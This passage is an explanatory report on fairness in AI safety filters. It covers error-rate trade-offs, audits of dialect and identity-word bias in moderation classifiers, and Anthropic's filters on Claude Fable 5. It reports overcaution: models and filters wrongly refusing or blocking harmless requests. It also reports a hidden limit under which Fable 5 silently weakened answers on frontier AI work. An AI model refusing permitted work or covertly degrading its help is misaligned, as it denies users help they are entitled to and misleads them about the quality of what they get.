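The simple rule also assumes that a correct flag prevents the whole harm. A warning may come too late, or the target may ignore it. An attack might also have failed anyway, as when a Ferrari employee exposed an impersonator by asking a question only the real executive could answer. Ho and colleagues distinguish detection from prevention, and propose measuring prevention by comparing a defense with a control condition that has no defense.

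If a blocked user can rephrase the request or find the same information elsewhere, blocking might avert only 40 percent of the expected harm. Blocking 5,000 messages with the word would then prevent 4,000 units of harm, less than the 4,999 units caused by the wrongful flags, so the operator should let the messages through. A milder response could still be justified. In Ho and colleagues' example, more false alarms may be acceptable when the response is to call someone back before a large money transfer than when it is to block routine calls.

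### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

The operator in the million-message example could treat the two groups alike without sacrificing any measure of fairness. The base rates are equal, so lowering the dialect's false positive rate to 1 percent would also raise its precision to 8.7 percent. When base rates differ, a filter generally can't have both equal precision and equal error rates for both groups.

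Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave an equation that explains why:

false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

The equation follows from the definitions. Precision determines how many wrongful flags there are for each correct one, and the base rate determines how many harmless messages there are for each harmful one. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, the group with a larger share of harmful messages must have a higher false positive rate, because it has fewer harmless messages for each wrongful flag.

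Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is harmful in one group and 2 in 1,000 in another, and a filter catches 95 percent of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones in both. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is 8.7 percent in the first group and 16.0 percent in the second. If the filter still caught 95 percent of the second group's harmful messages, its precision there would fall to 8.7 percent only if it wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the harmless ones. Innocent members of the second group would then face twice the risk of a wrongful flag because other people in their group send more harmful messages.

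This conflict became famous through COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to be labeled high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. In the data Chouldechova analyzed, from 6,150 defendants in one county, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If precision and true positive rates were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

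Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- A score means the same probability of harm in each group.
- Harmless cases have the same average score in each group.
- Harmful cases have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. They can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof applies to human judgment as well as to software.

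Requiring equal flag rates doesn't resolve the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, equal flag rates are incompatible with equal error rates, and also with scores that mean the same thing in each group. If two groups have equal error rates, the gap in their flag rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. When base rates differ, the flag rates can therefore be equal only if the filter flags harmful and harmless content at the same rate. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) likewise concludes that achieving both equal flag rates and equal error rates with unequal base rates amounts to random selection.

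These proofs treat behavior as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let people respond to penalties. An institution first equalizes error rates, then adjusts the penalties until both groups break the rules equally often, which removes the conflict. But this may require different penalties for the same decision. For instance, a platform might have to suspend members of one group for longer than members of another, which would be hard to defend. Penn and Patty find that equal penalties are enough in some circumstances.

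An operator therefore has to choose a measure that suits the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. For a screening test that only leads to a second look, equal rates of missed cases may matter more. If a safety filter's flag removes a post or counts toward a suspension, the false positive rate is the best measure for innocent users, because it gives their chance of being penalized. Precision is more useful to a reviewer deciding how far to trust a flag.

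Base rates also depend on who labels the harm. Sap and colleagues found that raters called fewer tweets in African American English (AAE) offensive when prompted to think about the author's race. If a company uses labels from raters who weren't prompted this way, part of the apparent difference in behavior between groups comes from the labels. The company could still argue that this difference makes a gap in false positive rates mathematically unavoidable.

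### Unequal flag rates and unequal error rates

A filter can flag one group more often because the group posts more harmful content or because the filter makes more mistakes on the group's posts. The table shows both cases for an imaginary platform, with 10,000 posts in each column.

| | Group A | Group B, if it posts more harmful content | Group B, if the filter makes more mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
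| Harmful posts | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Wrongful flags | 95 | 80 | 1,280 |
| All flags | 495 | 1,680 | 1,680 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | 13.5% |

Group B receives 1,680 flags in both cases. Someone who saw only the totals couldn't tell a filter that flags innocent users at the same rate in each group from one that is over 13 times as likely to flag them in group B. The four-fifths rule, a rough US test for disparate impact, also compares outcomes rather than errors.

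Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues examined a dispute of this kind in *Nature* in 2024. American conservatives had long accused social media companies of bias for suspending them more often. According to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), the researchers identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared hashtags about the 2020 presidential election. They sampled 9,000, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

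The team then looked at which news the two groups had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, and so did politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Seven other datasets, covering 16 countries, showed similar associations between conservatism and sharing low-quality news.

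David Rand, one of the researchers, concluded that even a neutral policy against low-quality news would sanction conservatives more. The evidence supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that Twitter's policy was neutral. The researchers compared suspension rates with sharing habits, and they say their analysis doesn't rule out bias. To calculate a false positive rate, they would need to know which of the suspended users had broken no rule. The sample also consisted of politically active users, who may not represent conservatives or liberals in general.

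A follow-up tested whether the difference in behavior depends on who judges the posts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used Community Notes, a system in which X users propose corrections to posts and X publishes only those rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. Republicans had written 60 percent of the posts with proposed notes and 70 percent of those with notes rated helpful. The gap grew, although the requirement for agreement should have narrowed it if biased users were simply targeting Republicans. Posting volume doesn't explain the gap either, since a random sample of posts contained more from Democrats.

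When harm is rare, differences in behavior can explain less of a gap in flag rates. In the million-message example, the filter flags 3.1 percent of dialect messages and 1.1 percent of Standard English messages. If the filter's error rates for the dialect matched those for Standard English, about 2.2 percent of dialect messages would have to be harmful to produce that gap, 22 times the share in Standard English. A large gap in flag rates for a rare harm therefore suggests unequal false positive rates, unless the groups behave very differently.

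## What audits have measured for dialects and identity words

A gap in flag rates between groups can come from people's behavior or from a filter's mistakes, so an audit of mistakes needs text whose harmfulness is already known. Some auditors rewrite one message in several ways so that only the dialect or identity word should differ, which keeps the meaning steady but produces artificial text. Others compare error rates between groups on collections that people have already labeled. This text is more natural, but the results depend on the labels.

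### The same picture in six varieties of English

The unmade bed example came from a study Kim and colleagues published in August 2026. They had GPT-5.4, a language model, translate each of 4,616 Standard English image prompts into African American English (AAE), Chicano English, colloquial Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English. This produced 23,080 dialect prompts, each paired with its original.

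The team sent the prompts to three filters. NSFW-T is the open-source classifier that flagged the unmade bed. LatentGuard flags a prompt if it is similar enough to a set of harmful concepts. OpenAI's moderation service scores text for several kinds of harm. The table shows each filter's false positive rate.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.6% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
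| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| African American | 32.4% | 8.1% | 0.1% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 0.2% |

Which dialects get extra wrongful flags, if any, depends on the filter. NSFW-T wrongly flagged Chicano English most often. LatentGuard wrongly flagged Singaporean English and AAE most often, and its rate for Chicano English was no higher than for Standard English. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 5 of the 2,400 harmless prompts in Standard English, and dialect made almost no difference.

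OpenAI's service had a false positive rate below half a percent in every variety tested, but it missed 70.0 percent of the harmful prompts in Standard English, 73.1 percent in AAE and 74.6 percent in Jamaican English. A smaller test found the same tendency in German and Arabic. The service missed 68.1 percent of harmful prompts in Standard German and 75.9 percent in Bavarian, and it missed 72.3 percent in Modern Standard Arabic and 74.8 percent in Egyptian Arabic. *AfriGuard* (2026), which tested filters in African languages, found that specialized safety classifiers did worse than general language models, partly because they refused too much and partly because they missed harm.

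LatentGuard missed 47.6 percent of harmful prompts in African American English (AAE) and 62.7 percent in Standard English. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, which is confusing because the filter is supposed to flag harmful prompts. The doubling of its false positive rate on harmless prompts is better evidence that it disadvantages AAE speakers.

Part of that increase may have little to do with dialect. As a control, the team added random typos to the Standard English prompts. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so they explain almost none of its increase for AAE or Chicano English. But they raised LatentGuard's rate by 3.1 points, compared with 4.3 for AAE, so most of LatentGuard's extra wrongful flags on AAE could be a reaction to unfamiliar text in general. The team's conclusion that filters respond to the dialects themselves is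 well supported for NSFW-T but much less so for LatentGuard's errors on harmless prompts.

Unlike translation, typing errors damage words without adding new ones. A prompt for a photo of a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 on NSFW-T in Standard English, 0.04 with typing errors and 0.92 in AAE. But the AAE version had the boy "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and the filter may have reacted to "sick", which plenty of people who don't speak AAE use to mean impressive.

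No native speaker wrote or checked the translations. The team's back-translation test suggests that the meaning survived, but it can't show whether anyone writes this way. The AAE version of the bedroom prompt oddly combines light coming through "da window" with "35mm lens, f/2.0". Real speakers might get fewer wrongful flags than the table suggests if the translation model exaggerated their dialect, or more if it left out features that trigger the filter. Kim and colleagues say that the prompts don't represent any speech community.

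The researchers also checked whether the bias came from the image generator. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image model, without a filter and had two automatic classifiers score the pictures for toxicity. Dialect shifted the average scores by less than 2 points, so the gap came mainly from the systems that process the text.

Results from two further safety tools support this. PromptGuard adds a learned instruction to the prompt, and Safe Latent Diffusion steers the picture as it is generated. The team counted how often each tool made a harmless picture match its request much less well. PromptGuard did so for 20 percent of pictures in Standard English, 40 percent in Indian English and 50 percent in Chicano English. Safe Latent Diffusion did so for less than 1 percent in every variety. Indian English speakers would thus have fared worse than Standard English speakers with PromptGuard,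 although NSFW-T had treated them like everyone else. The measure is crude, since either censorship or a change in style can make a picture match its request less well.

### How little dialect text the retrained filter needed

To test whether unbalanced training data could cause the gap, Kim and colleagues trained new classifiers with the same architecture as NSFW-T, varying the share of Standard English in the training data but not the total amount. They trained each version ten times from different random starting points and tested it on prompts that did not appear in its training data in any dialect. Each group in the table combines a variety of English with a label, such as harmless prompts in Jamaican English.

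| Standard English in the training data | Average gap in false positive rate | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.5 points | 68.2% |
| 99.5% | 5.2 points | 84.6% |
| 99% | 0.1 points | 99.5% |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | 0.0 points | 99.95% |

The classifier trained only on Standard English was still 95 percent accurate overall.

Surprisingly, 1 percent of the training set was enough to remove nearly all of the gap. The full set contained roughly 4,150 prompts, so 1 percent was about 42 prompts, or eight for each dialect. Kim and colleagues say that balanced safety data is practically infeasible for dialects with little available text, but in their own experiment a few dozen examples worked almost as well.

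At half a percent, showing the classifier the dialect examples more often during training also cut the gap from 5.2 to 3.0 points. A more complicated method, which also focused training on whichever group had the worst errors, cut it only to 2.9.

The experiment is good evidence that a lack of dialect examples can produce the gap without any biased labels, but it is a poor guide to how much data an operator should collect. A real filter would probably need far more than eight examples per dialect. The same language model wrote the dialect prompts for training and testing, and it may have used the same few markers repeatedly. The harmful prompts came from a collection of risky prompts and the harmless ones from photo captions, so the classifier could have learned to tell the two sources apart. Accuracy was close to 100 percent, which suggests that the task was easy. The results for classifiers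 with little or no dialect data also varied a lot between training runs.

### Real tweets and stated identities

Using real tweets avoids the problem of artificial dialect, but two sets of tweets can differ in much more than dialect. For *How AI Fails* (2025), Ghimire used a public collection of tweets in which a model had estimated the dialect of each one. He ran toxic-bert, a free and widely used toxicity classifier, on 10,000 tweets rated more than 80 percent likely to be in AAE and 10,000 rated more than 80 percent likely to be in Standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for Standard English. The average "identity hate" score was low for both, but about nine times higher for AAE (0.046 versus 0.005).

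Toxic-bert also flagged more of the AAE tweets at every threshold except the very ends of the scale. Ghimire calls these figures false positive rates, but he assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so the figures only measure the share of tweets flagged. The AAE tweets may have contained more swearing, which Harris and colleagues found caused many such flags. The dialect labels are also imprecise. One tweet in the AAE sample reads only "Smh", an abbreviation of "shaking my head" that is common far beyond AAE.

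A minority of high-scoring tweets pulled up the AAE average, so it doesn't represent the typical tweet. The median AAE tweet scored about 0.05, so at least half would pass at any ordinary threshold. Toxic-bert is also an old model, and its developers now recommend a successor that Ghimire didn't test.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tried to separate the effect of stating an identity from the effect of writing in a dialect. They gave two open language models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In some versions the user introduced himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others the user gave no introduction and wrote the instruction in AAE, Singaporean English or Standard English. The study used no separate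 filter, so it measured the models' own refusals.

Saying that the user was Black raised Gemma's probability of refusing by 7.5 percentage points compared with saying that he was white. Saying that he was Singaporean lowered it by 1.8 points. Qwen never refused.

Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Since the prompts were sentence fragments, these evasions may reflect confusion as much as caution. Users who said they were white received the most outright refusals, 15 of the 38. Still, Gemma completed 706 fragments for some versions of the user but not for others, so the wording around the fragment affected its response.

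Haq and Saldías also conclude that dialect gets around the model's safeguards, because evasions dropped from 630 when the user said he was Black to 116 when the instruction was in AAE. But the plain Standard English instruction produced only 95 evasions. Like the AAE instruction, it had no introduction, so leaving out the introduction may explain most of the drop. Singaporean English fits their conclusion better, with 16 evasions. The evidence for each dialect is also limited, because it comes from a single artificial instruction, which for AAE began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this".

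These results differ by filter, dialect and type of error, so a useful claim about how filters treat dialect has to specify all three. AAE sharply raised wrongful flags from NSFW-T and slightly raised the share of harmful prompts that OpenAI's service missed, but it made little difference to Gemma's refusals. Chicano English speakers had the highest false positive rate on NSFW-T and an ordinary one on LatentGuard.

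### Commercial services and text about groups

Audits of identity words usually study text that mentions a group, regardless of who wrote it. A high false positive rate for text about Jewish people affects Jewish users more than other users if they write about Jewish people more often, but it also affects historians and journalists who write about them.

Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. They used four labeled collections of text, each about half hateful and half harmless. The table gives the results for two of these, a set of fairly long online comments and a set of posts in which the hostility is often implied through stereotypes.

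| Service | Comments: harmless, flagged | Comments: hateful, missed | Stereotypes: harmless, flagged | Stereotypes: hateful, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3 percent of the harmless comments, 21.8 percent of the harmless posts in the stereotype collection, and 42.3 percent of those in a third collection of short and often crude posts. Every service wrongly flagged more than 40 percent of the harmless posts in that third collection. A company could easily misjudge one of these services by testing it on the wrong kind of text.

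Some groups fared much worse than the averages. In a partly machine-written collection, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, though only 200 were hateful. It therefore wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts. Across services, filters wrongly flagged many texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people and often missed hate speech against disabled people.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found a similar imbalance in 21 open-weight language models. The models often refused harmless prompts that mentioned prominent racial and religious groups, but consistently failed to block attacks on disabled people. Making a filter more sensitive to every group would therefore block those attacks but also refuse more harmless prompts about race and religion. In the 2024 audit, the services flagged harmless text about LGBTQIA+ people and also missed much of the implied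 hate aimed at them.

To isolate the effect of identity words, Hartmann's team replaced a word for a dominant group, such as "white", with a word for a marginalized one in the same sentence and compared the scores. They tested about 25,700 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service and in both sets of pairs. Words for women and Black people raised it a little. Words for Latino people usually produced lower scores than "white". The real posts contained too few words for disabled people to support a conclusion, and the templates had none.

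The results of the swaps didn't always match the error rates. Google's service made many mistakes on text about Muslims, yet swapping in a word for Muslims had no large effect on its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the service may have reacted to accompanying words, such as "Islam". If so, correcting the score for "Muslim" alone would do little to fix the problem. Panda and colleagues met the same difficulty when they blanked out identity words.

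### When the majority gets more wrongful flags

Harmless text about marginalized groups isn't always the most likely to be wrongly flagged. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) tested Perspective, moderation services from Google and OpenAI, Llama Guard (a chatbot filter based on Meta's Llama models) and Anthropic's Claude, prompted to moderate. They divided the false positive rate for text about each of nine groups by the overall rate. For services that return scores, they compared median scores in the same way. A ratio of 2 means that harmless text about a group is wrongly flagged at twice the overall rate, or gets twice the overall median score.

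About 544,000 of the texts came from collections of comments, tweets and similar writing made for traditional moderation. Another 24,000 were meant to resemble what people write with generative AI, and most of these were summaries of films and television episodes. The table shows the group with the highest ratio in each case.

| Service | Comments and similar text | Summaries and similar text |
|---|---|---|
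| Perspective (scores) | LGBT people, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |
| Google (scores) | Non-Christian religions, 1.20 | Non-Christian religions, 3.58 |
| OpenAI (flags) | Non-Christian religions, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard (flags) | White people, 2.33 | Non-Christian religions, 2.35 |
| Claude (flags) | White people, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |

White people and men had the highest ratio in five of the ten cases. Text about non-Christian religions was the only category that every service treated more harshly in a regression that controlled for text length and the other groups mentioned. Perspective had the smallest disparities, and it gave harmless text about women and nonwhite people lower scores than comparable text. Proebsting and colleagues see this as evidence that work on the problem is effective, because Jigsaw has been working on it since Dixon and colleagues' experiments.

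The ratios need to be read together with the overall rates. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the newer kind of text, so a ratio of 5 means it flagged roughly 15 percent of acceptable text about men. For Claude the figure was about 25 percent.

Violence in the films, rather than their focus on men, may have triggered those flags. The researchers read 50 of OpenAI's wrongful flags on the newer texts, and 29 concerned violence. If films about men contain more fights and shootings, a filter that reacts to violence will flag their summaries more often, even if it ignores words for men. The film summaries were not paired, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

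The reasons for wrongful flags also differed by group. Filters tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about non-Christian religions as hate, and text about both gay and straight people as sexual. Google's results are harder to interpret because its service also labels harmless topics, including "Religion & Belief". A high score for one of these topics may accurately describe the text, and it becomes a wrongful flag only if a site's owner or an auditor treats the topic as a violation.

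The researchers counted a film summary as acceptable if the film was rated PG-13 or milder, which saved them from labeling thousands of texts by hand. That standard is reasonable for a service open to teenagers, but an operator that forbids all violence would consider some of these "wrongful" flags correct.

### The same service at the top and the bottom

Achara and Chhabra tested the services of OpenAI, Google, Perspective and Clarifai, and found Google's the fairest and OpenAI's the least fair. Hartmann's team found nearly the opposite, with Google's performing worst overall and OpenAI's showing the least bias in the word swaps. The two teams measured different things, so both could be right.

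Achara and Chhabra mainly used a measure called demographic parity:

gap = | share flagged in the minority group − share flagged in the majority group |

The gap for OpenAI's service was 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender and 5.1 for ethnicity. Sexual orientation had the largest gap in all four services. These figures include correct flags, so differences in real abuse could account for some of the gap. The formula also uses the absolute value of the difference, so the figures don't show which group the filter flagged more often.

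A filter can score well on this measure by treating every group equally badly. For comparison, the researchers included a hypothetical classifier that flags comments at random, and it scored as almost perfectly fair. Google's service had a score close to that. It also flagged a larger share of comments than the other services, and a filter that flags most comments from every group has little room for a large gap between groups.

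The ranking also depended on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 made Perspective's results more even and Google's less even. The main comparison used 0.5, which is below the 0.7 or higher that Perspective's developers recommend.

The meaning of a gap depends on which groups are compared. For disability, Achara and Chhabra used physical disability as the majority group and compared it with other disabilities, so OpenAI's gap of 3.3 points doesn't measure the difference between text that mentions disability and text that doesn't. The gaps also changed among comments that mentioned both ethnicity and gender, where OpenAI's ethnicity gap doubled to 10.4 points and its gender gap halved.

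### What a template test can miss

Template sentences can exaggerate bias, as Panda and colleagues found with "homosexual", but they can also conceal it. OpenAI trained its moderation service on sentences built from templates, and Proebsting and colleagues tested it on the templates that Dixon and colleagues had published. The service wrongly flagged almost no sentences for seven of the nine groups. For non-Christian religions, the ratio was 0.1 on the templates but 2.19 on the ordinary comments and tweets, so a developer who tested only on the templates would have missed the bias.

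OpenAI's service still wrongly flagged harmless template sentences about LGBT people at 3.59 times the usual rate, and those about straight people at 1.83 times. The service seems to have overflagged sentences about sexual orientation, whichever orientation they named.

Templates are most useful for showing that a single word changes a decision. Ghimire gave toxic-bert the sentence "That Muslim guy is pointing a gun at that lady" and it scored 0.90. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" lowered the score to 0.68. At a threshold of 0.7 the filter flags only the sentence about the Muslim man, and at 0.5 it flags both. The example shows that the word matters in that sentence, but not how often the difference would change the outcome for a real post.

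Swapping identity words in real posts gives a better idea of how a filter behaves, but harmless examples can be scarce. Hartmann and colleagues found that people had labeled 85 percent of the real posts containing neutral words for marginalized groups as hate speech. Swapping can also produce posts that make little sense, because an insult aimed at one group may not fit another.

### Labels that depend on the author

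All these error rates depend on each text having a correct label, but not every text with a reclaimed slur has one. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) collected 109 tweets for *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. In each tweet, someone with nonbinary pronouns in their profile seemed to use a slur without hostility. The researchers turned the tweets into templates and inserted eight slurs. Six transgender or nonbinary annotators then judged the results, two per text.

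The annotators judged each text twice, once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur targets and once assuming the author didn't. They judged 15.5 percent of the texts harmful if the author was a member and 82.4 percent harmful if the author was an outsider. For roughly two thirds of the texts, the right answer depended on who wrote them, so a filter that has only the words to go on must get one of the two cases wrong.

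The five models in the study, which are now old, mostly classified texts as though outsiders had written them. GPT-3.5 caught 97 percent of the harmful texts by group members, but only 18 percent of its flags on members' texts were correct. Flagging every text would have been correct about 15.5 percent of the time, so the model barely distinguished harmful texts from harmless ones. The two dedicated toxicity classifiers, Perspective and Detoxify, also missed more than half of the harmful texts by outsiders.

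Dorn and colleagues selected tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic. Similar classifiers were likely to fail on these tweets, so the results look worse than the models' ordinary performance. They also removed 88 texts on which one annotator saw harm and the other saw none, which works in the opposite direction. A human moderator would struggle with those texts too, and leaving them out makes the correct answers look more settled than they are.

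Giving a model more information helped somewhat. When the researchers told the models that a text's author belonged to the targeted group and added four worked examples, precision rose to 31 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 19 to 40 percent for Llama 2, an early open model from Meta. But this requires an operator to know an author's gender identity or sexual orientation, which many people have good reason not to disclose. Some texts indicate that the author belongs to the group, for instance by using "us" for it, but the models made poor use of this clue. Gemma's reaction to users who said they were Black suggests a further risk, that a model given someone's identity may use it in ways nobody intended.

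## Topics and tools: biology, security work and program names

Like a slur, a request for technical help can be hostile or not depending on who writes it. The same request to find weaknesses in a company's software could come from the company, which wants to fix them, or from a criminal who wants to exploit them. Questions about viruses and poisons can be just as ambiguous. AI companies have responded by treating whole subjects as signs of danger. Anthropic deliberately blocked nearly all of biology on Claude Fable 5, whereas classifiers usually learn to penalize a dialect by accident.

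### Biology on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and also gave a small group of approved users Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable would automatically send certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) to a weaker model. That model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and biology requests later went to Opus 5 instead.

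Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it was no longer sure this was enough, partly because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, they predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than models built specifically for work on proteins. Gene therapies use this kind of virus to deliver treatment, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

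Medicine and weapons research also overlap in simpler ways. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. The company says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months. It instead launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, and expected many false positives.

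If thresholds are set by weighing the harm from each kind of error, a filter this broad can be justified when misuse would be catastrophic. Everyone else got the model sooner, and people with biology questions still got answers from a capable older model. But this argument only justifies a temporary filter. Blocking a question about a cholesterol test protects nobody, and the company blocked such questions because its classifier couldn't yet tell them from dangerous ones.

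The fallback also didn't always work as the company intended. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that users complained that harmless requests triggered the filters and that sessions stopped in the middle of a task. A stopped session can disrupt someone's work much more than a slightly worse answer. The complaints don't show how often this happened, but Anthropic's own people agreed that the filters were too strict. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined the company a month earlier, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

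### Hidden limits on AI development

Karpathy's remark comes from a news story about a different restriction. As Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic disclosed in the model's 319-page system card, a document on its abilities and risks, that Fable would weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Users would not be notified, as they were when the biology and security filters switched models. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

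Researchers objected within hours. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. He was making a point about the restriction's breadth and gave no example of an affected user. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

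Anthropic had changed its policy by June 10. It kept the restriction but made it visible, and revised the system card to say that these safeguards no longer differed in kind from Fable's others. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, and apologized. The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

### The August rewrite

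The biology filter stayed broad for about two months. Its classifier learns from a "constitution," Anthropic's term for written rules that separate allowed content from content the company wants to block. Over several weeks, staff rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful content and research that could be used for good or harm.

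Anthropic announced the new version on August 7. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. The company said users should see far fewer of them when they ask about lab results, symptoms or biology coursework, and that healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so the update narrowed the proxy from biology in general to the kinds of biology that professionals do. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Later that month, it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but researchers in biology and chemistry remained limited to its Opus models.

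Anthropic says its classifier got better at telling harmless content from harmful content, but a higher threshold would also have reduced fallbacks. To confirm Anthropic's claim, an outsider would need the false positive and true positive rates from before and after the update, and the announcement gives neither rate.

### What Anthropic's percentages count

Anthropic has given several figures for Fable's filters, and it is easy to mistake some of them for error rates.

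| Figure | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 95% | June | Sessions on any subject that had no fallback |
| About 0.03% | June | Traffic affected by the hidden limits on AI development |
| Over 99% | July | Cases in which a new security classifier blocked one known jailbreak |
| About 85% | August | Reduction in biology-related fallbacks |
| About 60% | September | Reduction in security interventions per Claude Code session |

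The first figure includes everyone who used Fable to write letters or plan holidays. If 3 percent of sessions involved biology, and the filter triggered a fallback in all of those and no others, 97 percent of sessions would still have no fallback. The 0.03 percent figure has the same weakness, because a small share of all traffic can be a large share of AI researchers' requests.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, had prompted the United States to impose export controls. The new classifier blocked that technique in over 99 percent of cases. This July figure is a true positive rate for a single technique. It does not show how often the classifier blocks harmless requests, because a classifier that blocked every request would score 100 percent.

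The August figure comes closest to measuring wrongful flags, but fallbacks also include correct flags. The table shows three imaginary filters, each receiving 10,000 harmless biology requests and some requests it should block. All three have 85 percent fewer fallbacks after an update.

| | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests it should block | 500 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Fallbacks before | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
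| Wrongful fallbacks before | 9,500 | 8,600 | 8,600 |
| Fallbacks after | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Wrongful fallbacks after | 1,000 | 100 | 800 |
| False positive rate after | 10% | 1% | 8% |
| Requests it should block but misses after | 0 | 0 | 700 |

Filter A still flags ten times as many harmless requests as filter B. Filter C achieved part of its reduction by missing half of what it should catch. Anthropic's checks make filter C's case unlikely for Fable, but the 85 percent figure alone isn't enough to tell which of the three cases applies.

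Anthropic has described the 85 percent figure in two ways. In August, it described the figure as a fall in biology-related fallbacks of all kinds. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version of the model, said that the filters fired 85 percent less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Since the filter still blocks professional research, both descriptions can be accurate only if such research made up very little of what it blocked at launch.

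Even the narrower version is a relative change. If the first filter blocked nearly every elementary question, an 85 percent reduction would leave about 15 percent blocked. If it blocked half, 7.5 percent would remain blocked. Anthropic hasn't said which is closer to the truth, though its statement that it blocked almost all biology queries at launch suggests the higher figure.

The September figure for security work reflects both a better classifier and a looser rule. *Made with Fable 5.1* first says that the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives", and later that Claude Code users can expect around 60 percent fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from allowing people to use Fable to find software vulnerabilities. If 40 of a filter's 100 interventions were triggered by people looking for vulnerabilities, allowing that work would cut interventions by 40 percent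 even if the classifier got no better at telling defenders from attackers.

### Security work on Claude

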